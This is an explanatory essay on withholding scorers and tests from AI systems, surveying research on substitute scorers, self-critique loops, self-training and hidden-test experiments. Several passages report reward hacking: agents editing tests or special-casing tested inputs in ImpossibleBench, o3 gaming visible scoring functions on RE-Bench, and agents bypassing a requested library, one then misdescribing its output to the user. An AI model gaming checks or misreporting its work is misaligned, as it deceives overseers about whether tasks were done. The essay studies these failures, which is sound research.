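Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, dispute the idea that checking adds nothing on factual questions. They trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could supply the answer themselves. When training moved on to other facts, their ability to recall the old ones declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

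The same pattern appeared in commercial models with real facts. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but when given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. It could both produce and check very well-documented facts, such as recent share prices, but could do neither for old lottery numbers. The gap was therefore widest for facts that appeared only a moderate number of times in the model's training data.

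If the model could reject its own wrong scores as easily as it rejected the researchers' wrong scores, filtering would raise its accuracy on the basketball games from 50% to about 87%. But a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, so it will probably reject fewer of them. This may explain much of the disagreement with Song and colleagues, who had models filter their own answers. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-n selection, so the basketball result doesn't show that a model could improve its own answers by recognizing which are correct.

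The researchers also changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had a milder form of this problem with music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later. A system that used itself as a substitute scorer could easily make the same error and accept an out-of-date answer it would not have written.

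### Is checking generally easier than producing?

The belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one comes partly from computer science. NP is a large class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Generalised sudoku is one of the hardest problems in the class.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar argument to chains of reasoning. It describes statements as points on a map and valid inferences as roads between them. A model producing a proof has to find a route from the assumptions to the conclusion, and an early wrong turn can ruin everything after it. Checking the proof only requires confirming that each step follows a road.

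Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives an example from ordinary programming. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real.

Critics answer that NP is a biased sample, because it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but it is hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program does. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei thinks that checking is often easier but gives everyday exceptions. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence,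 but testing the diet would take years.

The critics' best point is that claims about all cases are hard to check. Confirming a reported bug is easy, but confirming any number of them doesn't show that none remain. That requires ruling out every possible bug, and a careless or hostile author can leave one anywhere in the program.

Defenders reply that nobody has to accept an answer that is hard to check. A person who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, and whoever multiplied the two primes can supply them as proof. This reply is fairly strong when a system checks its own work, because the system can choose to write a plain sorting function instead of a clever one and discard any candidate it can't confirm. The reply fails when no correct answer is easy to confirm, as with the diet.

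Language models complicate the argument because, as *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) observes, the same weights can write a text or compute how probable a given text is. The paper argues that producing and checking a text still differ, because a probability does not establish whether a text follows the rules, and because training has already done much of the work needed to write fluently.

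Neither side has a rule that covers every task. The measurements suggest that in mathematics and programming, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but that models benefit only if they check well enough.

### What disappears with the answer key

Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. A solution to a competition problem may be hard to check from scratch, but anyone with the answer key can check it at a glance. A good set of tests does the same for a program. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as hard as adding them, unless someone has already worked out the answer.

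A withheld scorer often contains this kind of advance work, so a task can be very easy for the designer to check but hard for the system, like the solar-cell questions that Claude judged with and without the key. The effect of withholding the scorer depends on how easily the system can check answers without the key.

Checking answers remains very easy for sorting, so a substitute scorer recovers most of the benefit of the hidden tests. The same is true of other tasks where the request itself defines a right answer but finding one takes many attempts, such as finding routes through a network, which Pythia-1B could recognise but not produce.

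If checking amounts to solving the task again, one more check adds little. Agreement between repeated attempts can still help, as it did for CodeT. In experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, taking the most common answer added 3.8 points without a verifier.

A system that is nearly always right gains little from a scorer, real or reconstructed, so withholding the scorer hardly affects the quality of its answers. The builder that Sion and April tested was such a system, and it passed every hidden suite.

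All of these measurements concern correctness. If the withheld scorer has quirks, such as giving longer answers higher scores, a wide gap does not help the system find them.

### How much selection an imperfect substitute recovers

A simple model shows how the quality of a substitute translates into gains from search. The figures in this example are the author's own calculation. Suppose that a system writes n candidates for one task and picks the one that its reconstructed scorer ranks highest. Let S be the candidate's score from the reconstructed scorer and W its score from the withheld one. Both are on a scale where the average candidate scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the two scores are jointly normal with correlation r, then

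W = r × S + a remainder that is independent of S and averages zero

The system selects on S alone, so the remainder still averages zero for the winning candidate. The winner's expected value of S is m(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Its expected score on the withheld scorer is therefore

gain = r × m(n)

Picking the best of 100 candidates with the withheld scorer itself would give an expected gain of 2.51 standard deviations. A substitute whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the withheld scorer's would give about 1.76. Such a substitute recovers 70% of the gain for any number of candidates.

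Making up the remaining 30% through more search requires a large increase in n, because m(n) grows very slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that m(n) never exceeds √(2 log n) and approaches that bound as n increases. To reach 2.51 with a correlation of 0.7, the system needs an m(n) of about 3.58.

| Correlation r | Gain from 100 candidates | Candidates needed for a gain of 2.51 |
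|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | about 225 |
| 0.7 | 1.76 | about 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | about 2.2 million |

The substitute's one advantage is that the system can consult it without using up submissions. Ten verdicts from the real scorer would give a gain of 1.54, less than the substitute gives with 100 candidates and no real verdicts. A small allowance of real verdicts can therefore help a system less than a mediocre substitute and plenty of computing power.

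The correlation has to hold among candidate answers to the same task. A correlation measured across many tasks can be misleadingly high, because any two reasonable scorers will score answers to easy tasks higher than answers to hard ones. That agreement doesn't help a system choose between two answers to the same task.

### When harder selection finds the substitute's mistakes

In the normal model, more search always helps because large errors are so rare that a very high score nearly always indicates a good answer. If large errors are more common, the candidate with the highest score may be the one whose substitute score has the largest error.

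Suppose that good answers are worth 1 and bad ones 0, and that the substitute's score is this value plus an error. The next table shows the factor by which a given score multiplies the odds that the answer is good, for three kinds of error. The author also calculated these figures. Large errors are more common under the Laplace distribution than under the normal, and more common still under Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

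| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | astronomically large | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 is overwhelming evidence of a good answer. With Laplace errors, it is no better evidence than a score of 2. With Student's t errors, it is worse evidence than a score of 2, and a score of 100 is almost no evidence at all, because an error that large is nearly as likely on a bad answer as on a good one.

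Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version for best-of-n selection, assuming that true quality is bounded and that errors don't depend on it. As n grows, the winner's quality rises towards the maximum if errors are normally distributed, and to a plateau if they follow a Laplace distribution. If errors are heavy-tailed, as with Student's t, it eventually falls back to the average quality of an unselected answer. A higher correlation between score and quality delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved a similar result for selecting answers whose score exceeds a threshold, and for training a model against a flawed reward.

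Even normal errors can do harm if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. This could easily happen with a substitute judge that gives most wrong answers a low score but finds a few of them extremely convincing. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and later hurts. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

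n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose that the averages differ by 1 and that correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, n* is about 270,000, and few systems would ever reach it. If theirs is 1.5, n* is about 7. The formula is a rough guide, since it ignores how common right answers are.

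So far, picking the highest-scoring answer seems to do harm only rarely in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the answers with the highest scores were worse than average, and all six involved writing short Python programs. With one reward model, accuracy was highest when selecting from two programs and 5.9 points lower when selecting from 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, and picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered it by 7.6 to 17.1 points compared with picking one at random. These were learned reward models that read the code, so the result doesn't carry over to substitutes that run tests.

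One of those three was a version of Starling with 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues had found that the scores of a Starling reward model of the same size looked light-tailed on ordinary chatbot text, meaning that extreme values were rare. The two findings are compatible, because a list of scores doesn't show whether the highest ones went to good answers. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores predicted harm poorly.

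An ordinary accuracy test can also miss the problem. When a system picks the best of 64 candidates, about half of its picks come from the top 1% of scores, and answers in that range have little effect on an average over all answers. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, a scorer ranked 82.8% of answer pairs correctly, yet using it to select answers still did harm. On the real reward models they tested, however, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted harm about as well as their measure, which uses only the top scores.

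The remedy is to stop searching sooner. Gui and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always choosing among 32. But they needed to know which answers were correct, and a system without the withheld scorer's verdicts lacks that information. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no verdicts. It splits the scores into a higher and a lower group, assumes that the higher group contains the right answers, and estimates n* from the two groups. The rule will fail if the substitute gives its highest scores to wrong answers.

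## Loops in which a system criticises and revises its own work

In a self-critique loop, the system uses its reconstructed scorer to find faults in an answer, then writes a new answer that addresses them. Repeating this can lead to answers that the system would almost never produce by sampling alone, whereas best-of-n selection can only choose among answers the system has already written.

### Draft, critique, revise

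The loop usually has four steps.

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. A critic, often the same model with different instructions, lists the draft's faults and may also grade it.
3. The generator reads the draft and the criticism and writes a revision.
4. The system decides whether to keep the revision and whether to go round again.

Two methods from 2023 made such loops popular. In *Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues, one model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues, a model writes notes on why an attempt failed and reads them before it tries again.

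If the designer withholds the scorer, the system's substitute has to supply the criteria for criticism and decide when the work is good enough. Early experiments sometimes used the real scorer for part of this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the Reflexion experiments used the correct answers to guide revision. They also found that in one Self-Refine task, writing sentences that contain a given set of concepts, a criticism prompt explained the task better than the original request did. The loop had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but most of this apparent gain came from telling the model a criterion it lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the original request, a single draft scored 81.8, and the loop lowered the score to 75.1.

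### Critique with evidence and critique by opinion

Running a sorting function on an empty list may reveal a crash, which gives the critic new information. If the critic only rereads the function, it has little to go on beyond the knowledge used to write it.

*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) measured this difference on transcripts of speech. A model corrected its own drafts, either from the text alone or with the recording. With only the text, it introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of the drafts that had none, depending on the collection. Some of these percentages are based on few drafts and count changes of spelling. In one case the model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", but it left the phrase alone when it had the audio. The recording helped mainly by making the model more cautious. With it, the model fixed slightly fewer errors (by 0.15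 to 0.74 percentage points) but introduced far fewer new ones (by 0.88 to 2.83 points).

Evidence helps only if the critic interprets it correctly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

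Running code also can't show whether the right thing was measured. In an earlier version of their work, Zhao and colleagues studied agents that repeatedly revised programs using feedback from running them. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors, the agent raised an easily computed measure of performance without improving performance on the real task. The figure was 46.8% for a set of algorithm-design problems.

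### When a round of revision helps

A simple model shows how good a critic has to be. The model and the figures in its examples are the author's own. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, d the chance that the critic flags a wrong answer, f the chance that it flags a right one, and q the chance that a revision is right. The system revises only the answers that the critic flags. It gains when it fixes a wrong answer and loses when it spoils a right one:

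accuracy after one round = p + (1 − p)dq − pf(1 − q)

The round therefore helps only if

(1 − p)dq > pf(1 − q)

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions with p = 0.8, d = 0.5 and q = 0.6. The critic flags 100 of the 200 wrong answers, and revision fixes 60 of those. If f is 0.1, the critic also flags 80 of the 800 right answers, revision spoils 32 of them, and accuracy rises to 0.828. If f is 0.3, the critic flags 240 right answers, revision spoils 96, and accuracy falls to 0.764. The break-even value of f is just under 0.19.

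Rearranging the condition shows how selective the critic must be:

d / f > [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − q) / q ]

In the example, the critic must flag wrong answers at least 2.7 times as often as right ones. If p were 0.95 and q stayed the same, the minimum would rise to 12.7 times, because a more accurate system has more right answers that revision could spoil and fewer wrong ones that it could fix.

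The requirement would be much weaker if a revision were as good as a fresh attempt. Then q would equal p, and the condition would reduce to d > f, so any critic better than chance would help. Even the careless critic with f = 0.3 would raise accuracy, to 0.832. But a revision usually isn't a fresh attempt, because the generator's input now includes the critic's verdict that its answer is wrong. If the answer was right, this makes the generator more likely to switch to a different one.

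*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses an equivalent formula with two quantities that are easier to measure. The recovery rate, dq in the author's model, is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes. The harm rate, f(1 − q), is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. Two of the models Zhang tested had the same recovery rate but opposite results.

| Model and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy |
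|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The larger model spoiled right answers far less often, but it had so many of them that it still lost more than it gained.

If both rates stay constant over many rounds, accuracy settles at

recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

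whatever it was at the start. In the 1,000-question example, the rates are 0.30 and 0.04 with the better critic, so accuracy approaches 88%. With the worse critic it approaches 71%. A round helps when current accuracy is below this level and hurts when it is above. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes work by Liu and Meng that puts the same two rates into a model of repeated self-revision. Real loops probably stall sooner than the formula implies, because a critic that misses an error once will tend to miss it again.

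### Revision without the answer key in 2023

Huang and colleagues compared loops with and without access to the correct answers. The loops with access stopped as soon as the model's answer was right. In the others, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The last column gives the accuracy after two rounds.

| Model and questions | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
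|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, f is zero because the loop never revises a right answer. The common-sense questions were also multiple choice, so a model could gain by guessing again whenever the loop continued. A system without the real scorer has neither advantage.

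GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions dropped sharply because the model changed right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer nudged it towards choosing another. Llama-2 first answered 62.0% of the mathematics problems correctly, but after one round of revision it scored between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on which of three wordings of the review request it received. GPT-4 was tested on 200 questions per set, so its two-point fall on the common-sense questions is a net loss of about four correct answers.

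They also tested whether having copies of a model criticise each other's answers improves accuracy more than sampling the same number of independent answers. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated the mathematics problems reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses per problem, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### What newer models achieve

Later models can gain from revision without outside feedback, although the gain depends heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, prompted five models to review their own answers. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Such assignments are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from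 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

On a broader reasoning benchmark, models improved more on the parts whose answers two model judges had rated easier to check (correlation 0.65). This agrees with the earlier evidence that a substitute scorer helps most where answers are easy to check.

A gain in accuracy after revision doesn't always mean that the model found its mistakes. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain, while abandoning 77% of its right answers. DeepSeek V3.1 rose significantly, from 13.5% to 20.0%, while abandoning 63% of its right answers. When a model starts with so few right answers, it can raise its score by changing its answers almost at random. Stav and colleagues compared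 revision with a single answer, not with a vote among several, so some of the gains may be no larger than the extra computing would have produced without revision.

Zhang's wider survey of 29 open models on three tasks was less favourable, with revision lowering accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations. In a separate test on the reading questions, all five revision prompts lowered average accuracy. With more forceful instructions to switch answers, the model lost more correct answers for each wrong one it fixed.

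Training can make a model a more careful reviser. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained on a stronger model's long written reasoning, corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers in school mathematics and made 4.2% of its right answers wrong, raising its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, another reasoning model, was already right on 92.5% of the same problems. It corrected 27 answers and made 31 right answers wrong. A length limit cut off about half of its first attempts, so these figures often reflect unfinished reasoning.

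*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that results like Phi's occur because stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction, while weaker models make shallow ones that are easy to fix. This may be true, but the break-even condition predicts much the same pattern without that assumption. At 92.5% accuracy, a harm rate of just 2.5% cancelled the gains from Phi's 27% recovery rate.

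Training a model specifically to check its own work seems to improve mostly its first answer. Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen models only to judge their own solutions, and found that the 1.5-billion-parameter version then solved more problems on every benchmark than a copy trained to solve them. When a system checks its work as it reasons, a separate round of criticism has less to fix.

Zhang also used a classifier to decide in advance which answers to revise, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On a cause-and-effect task, a Qwen coding model lost its entire 27.6-point gain from revision under the selective approach, because the classifier almost never allowed a useful revision. Zhang treats these comparisons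 as exploratory. The classifiers were also trained using correct answers, which a system facing a withheld scorer may not have.

### Essays that improved only in the judge's opinion

Mathematics problems have right answers, which limit how far a critic can drift. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied essay editing, which has no right answer. They took 23 personal essays written by people for college applications and had a model edit each one over five rounds. The same model also judged the essays, giving written feedback and scores from 1 to 10. The model had a rubric in both roles, covering grammar, depth of ideas, detail and style. Three trained human raters also scored each version with the same rubric, seeing only one version at a time.

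With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores started close to the human scores and climbed well above them. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The two sets of scores agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. On the other items, human raters saw the essays either stop improving after the first round or get worse.

The judge had the same rubric as the human raters, but its grades still drifted away from theirs. So even if a system correctly infers a hidden rubric, its own grades may become inaccurate once it starts optimising for them.

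Shared context seems to have caused much of the drift. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the preceding conversation, gave scores similar to the human ones. The gap between the model's scores and the human ones was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Using a critic with a fresh context is therefore an easy precaution. Such a critic also caught more faults in Sion and April's software tests.

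GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human ratings of its essays rose in later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. This is tentative because the study covered only 23 essays and two models from one company, and current models are far more capable than either.

### Training on the majority answer

A developer can use a system's judgement of its own work to change its weights permanently. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used agreement among a model's own answers as the substitute scorer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The researchers treated the most common final answer as correct and gave each solution a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeated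 with new problems.

As with CodeT's groups of programs, this relies on wrong answers differing from one another. When they do, training strengthens the right answer even if the model usually misses it, but if many solutions share a mistake, training strengthens the mistake.

On two of three training sets, the self-trained model at first roughly matched the best results of a model trained on the true answers, and on all three it about doubled the original model's accuracy on new competition problems. On DAPO, the third set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at three-quarters of what training on the true answers eventually achieved, then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed with longer training on one of the other sets.

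The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This strategy maximises a reward that measures only agreement, since 32 identical answers always agree. Learning to solve the problems also raises agreement, but only until giving the same answer every time becomes easier to learn.

A small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop. A system that can't get any real verdicts wouldn't detect the peak in its performance, because the collapse that follows looks like a sudden improvement in its own evaluations.

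The failure can also be mild. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model in rounds on school mathematics and tested it on 500 harder problems. Training on majority answers raised accuracy from 45.5% to 49.0% after two rounds, but accuracy fell to 48.0% by the fifth. When the model trained on solutions whose final answers were correct, accuracy also peaked early, at 47.2%. When solutions also had to pass checks on their reasoning, accuracy kept rising to the end and reached 51.2%. One percentage point is only five problems, so the differences between methods are less certain than the general pattern.

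Self-training also works on test questions whose answers are hidden. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the test questions using only its own majority answers, and its majority vote on those questions became more accurate. A designer who withholds the answer key but releases the questions therefore leaves room for this kind of optimisation.

### Drift towards predictable text

Open-ended writing has no final answer to vote on, so developers have tried using the model's own confidence as the reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* gives a short proof that this creates a triviality bias, in which text gets a high reward just for being predictable, as a repeated final answer does in mathematics. For example, a fixed scoring model might give three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward for each word is the logarithm of its probability, so the rewards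 are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. A writing model that chooses words in those proportions gets −0.90 on average. One that always picks the likeliest word gets −0.51, and no mixture can do better, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

Training a model on its own confidence did modest damage in the experiments. For a Qwen model that had already learned from good examples, it raised the score on a long-form writing benchmark from 83.1 to 84.5, while the paper's corrected reward, which brings in a generalist model for comparison, raised it to 86.3. For DeepWriter-8B, training on confidence alone lowered the score for literature and arts from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected reward raised it to 74.2.

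Model judges gave all of these scores. Given the results of the essay experiment, a small rise in such a score is only weak evidence that human readers would like the writing more.

### Preferring one's own work

A critic can also be biased towards its own work, and in a loop this may lead it to reject a better alternative. This bias is common but not universal. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and rank the answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and seven still did so when the researchers removed the rubric. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding authorship would not be much of a safeguard. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favoured their own work. Nine were biased against it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most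 strongly, and three showed no clear bias.

Some of a model's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may come from failing to spot the errors in them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared each judge's preference for its own answers with a baseline from models of similar ability. Correcting for this baseline removed almost all of the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still favoured their own answers.

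The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since a different critic of the same ability would cure favouritism but not ignorance. Both problems make the critic flag fewer wrong answers, and favouritism should make it flag fewer right answers too. If d and f both fall by half, then by the break-even formula the effect of a round also halves, whether that effect was good or bad. A complacent critic therefore misses chances to improve weak drafts, but does less harm to a system that is usually right.

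### Optimisation pressure without accuracy

The fourth premise of the argument against withholding was that using a substitute scorer brings back what the designer wanted to prevent. A loop certainly brings back the search, because the system can keep revising its work to raise the substitute's score for as many rounds as its resources allow, without ever seeing a real score. Where checking is mechanical, as with the logical formulas, the real score rises too, so withholding the scorer does little to limit the system.

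When the critic has only its own opinion to go on, the loop may raise only the grade the system gives itself. The designer then gets the distortions of optimising for a score, including inflated confidence and formulaic answers, without the better work that access to the real scorer might have produced. The withheld scorer is still useful as evidence in these cases. Human ratings revealed the flaws in the essays, and tests on new problems revealed the collapse in mathematics, because neither loop had been optimising for those scores.

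## What experiments with hidden tests found

The third premise of the argument against withholding was that a system will build a substitute scorer and use it. Researchers can check whether agents do this unprompted by giving them an ordinary task and hiding the tests. Running the same agents with access to the tests shows what withholding prevents, which is relevant to the fourth premise.

### Rebuilding a web table with and without the tests

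Ma and colleagues did both when they had agents rebuild a web data table. They used two versions of GitHub's Copilot coding agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each agent received a working table written in React, a framework for building web pages. It had to reproduce the table in Angular, a different framework, as a library of parts that other developers could reuse. The 222 hidden tests checked whether the copy behaved like the original, for instance when a user sorted or widened a column.

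In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In another six, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, and their instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last six, they had the same access but looser instructions that omitted this warning.

| Access to the tests | Agent | Tests passed in each run | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
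| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Results, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Results, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Results, looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Results, looser instructions | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The agents without access were unusually well equipped to build a substitute scorer, because the hard part of writing a test is usually knowing the correct output, and the original table supplied it. An agent could have opened both tables in a browser, performed the same actions in each and compared the results, but none did. They wrote unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and these didn't cover the behaviour that depends on a user's actions. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but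 decided that its unit tests were enough, and its library failed 33 of the hidden tests.

Agents given access to the tests worked towards passing them, and one ran the suite 114 times. The exception was the GPT-5.5 run that scored 161. It never ran the tests and produced a genuine but incomplete library, much like the runs without access.

The tests needed a demonstration page because a library does nothing until a page uses it. In the runs that bypassed the library, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into that page, and the library's version was either unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. In a Claude run that used its library properly, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a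 single 1,758-line file and no library, although its final message to the user described a set of standalone table components.

The 222 tests contained no errors, since a proper library would pass them all, but they didn't check where the code was. The request specified the location, so an agent that built its own scorer from the request might have included that check. Access to the real tests seems to have made the agents less careful about anything the tests left out. All three Claude runs without access wrote their own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library, while none of the six runs with access wrote either.

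The sample is small, with 18 runs on a single task, and another task might give a different result. If access made no difference, the chance that all seven runs that bypassed the library would be runs with access is about 2.5%. But the agents without access built no demonstration page, so they had nowhere to put code that bypassed the library, and the researchers had to write pages for them before scoring. The effect of the warning is even less certain, because the looser instructions also changed several other things.

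### Tests that contradict the specification

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass. For example, an altered test might require a function that checks for prime numbers to answer that 7 is not prime. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and to stop if a test contradicted it, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

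Cheating was common on tasks from SWE-bench Verified when agents could read and edit the test files. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to, while others wrote exceptions into their programs for the cases tested. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero. Read-only access stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still write exceptions.

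The experiment's design makes this fall nearly inevitable. A substitute scorer built from the specification would require the function to report that 7 is prime. To pass the hidden test, an agent would have to guess that the suite contained an error and that the error concerned 7, and nothing in the specification suggests either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding tests prevents agents from exploiting errors in them, but it provides no evidence about whether an agent can reconstruct a sound test. Most of the few remaining passes came from agents that had written their programs to handle unexpected tests in general.

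Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks. Read-only access restored those scores, so Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only.

Other measures reduced cheating too, but less consistently. On contest problems with contradictory tests, the strictest of four sets of instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same instructions. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1's. Hiding the tests has the advantage of not depending on whether the model follows instructions.

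### When the model can read the scoring function

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, reports a much larger difference. METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran an early version of OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which works out at no less than 30% of runs. On one of these tasks, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run.

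In the RE-Bench tasks, the model could read the whole scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to get around, and may also have prompted the model to consider doing so. But METR also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and that the two sets of tasks used different software to run the model. Either difference could explain some of the gap.

METR also looked for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected unusually high scores and, where they found cheating, read every run of that kind of task. On HCAST, they relied on another model to flag suspicious runs for review. When METR tried both methods on the same older runs, each missed cases the other found. Closer reading on RE-Bench may therefore account for part of the 43-fold difference. The comparison by Zhong and colleagues is smaller but more reliable, because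 they changed only the agents' access to the tests.

Instructions did little to stop o3 from planning to reward-hack on the one RE-Bench task where METR varied them. It planned to reward-hack in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward-hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer would have intended. With 20 attempts per prompt, these differences could easily be chance.

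### Expected answers that nobody could infer

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave 154 hard contest problems to three commercial coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each problem, the researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to a maximum of ten, and did not mention them to the agents. The agents could read, run and edit the rest.

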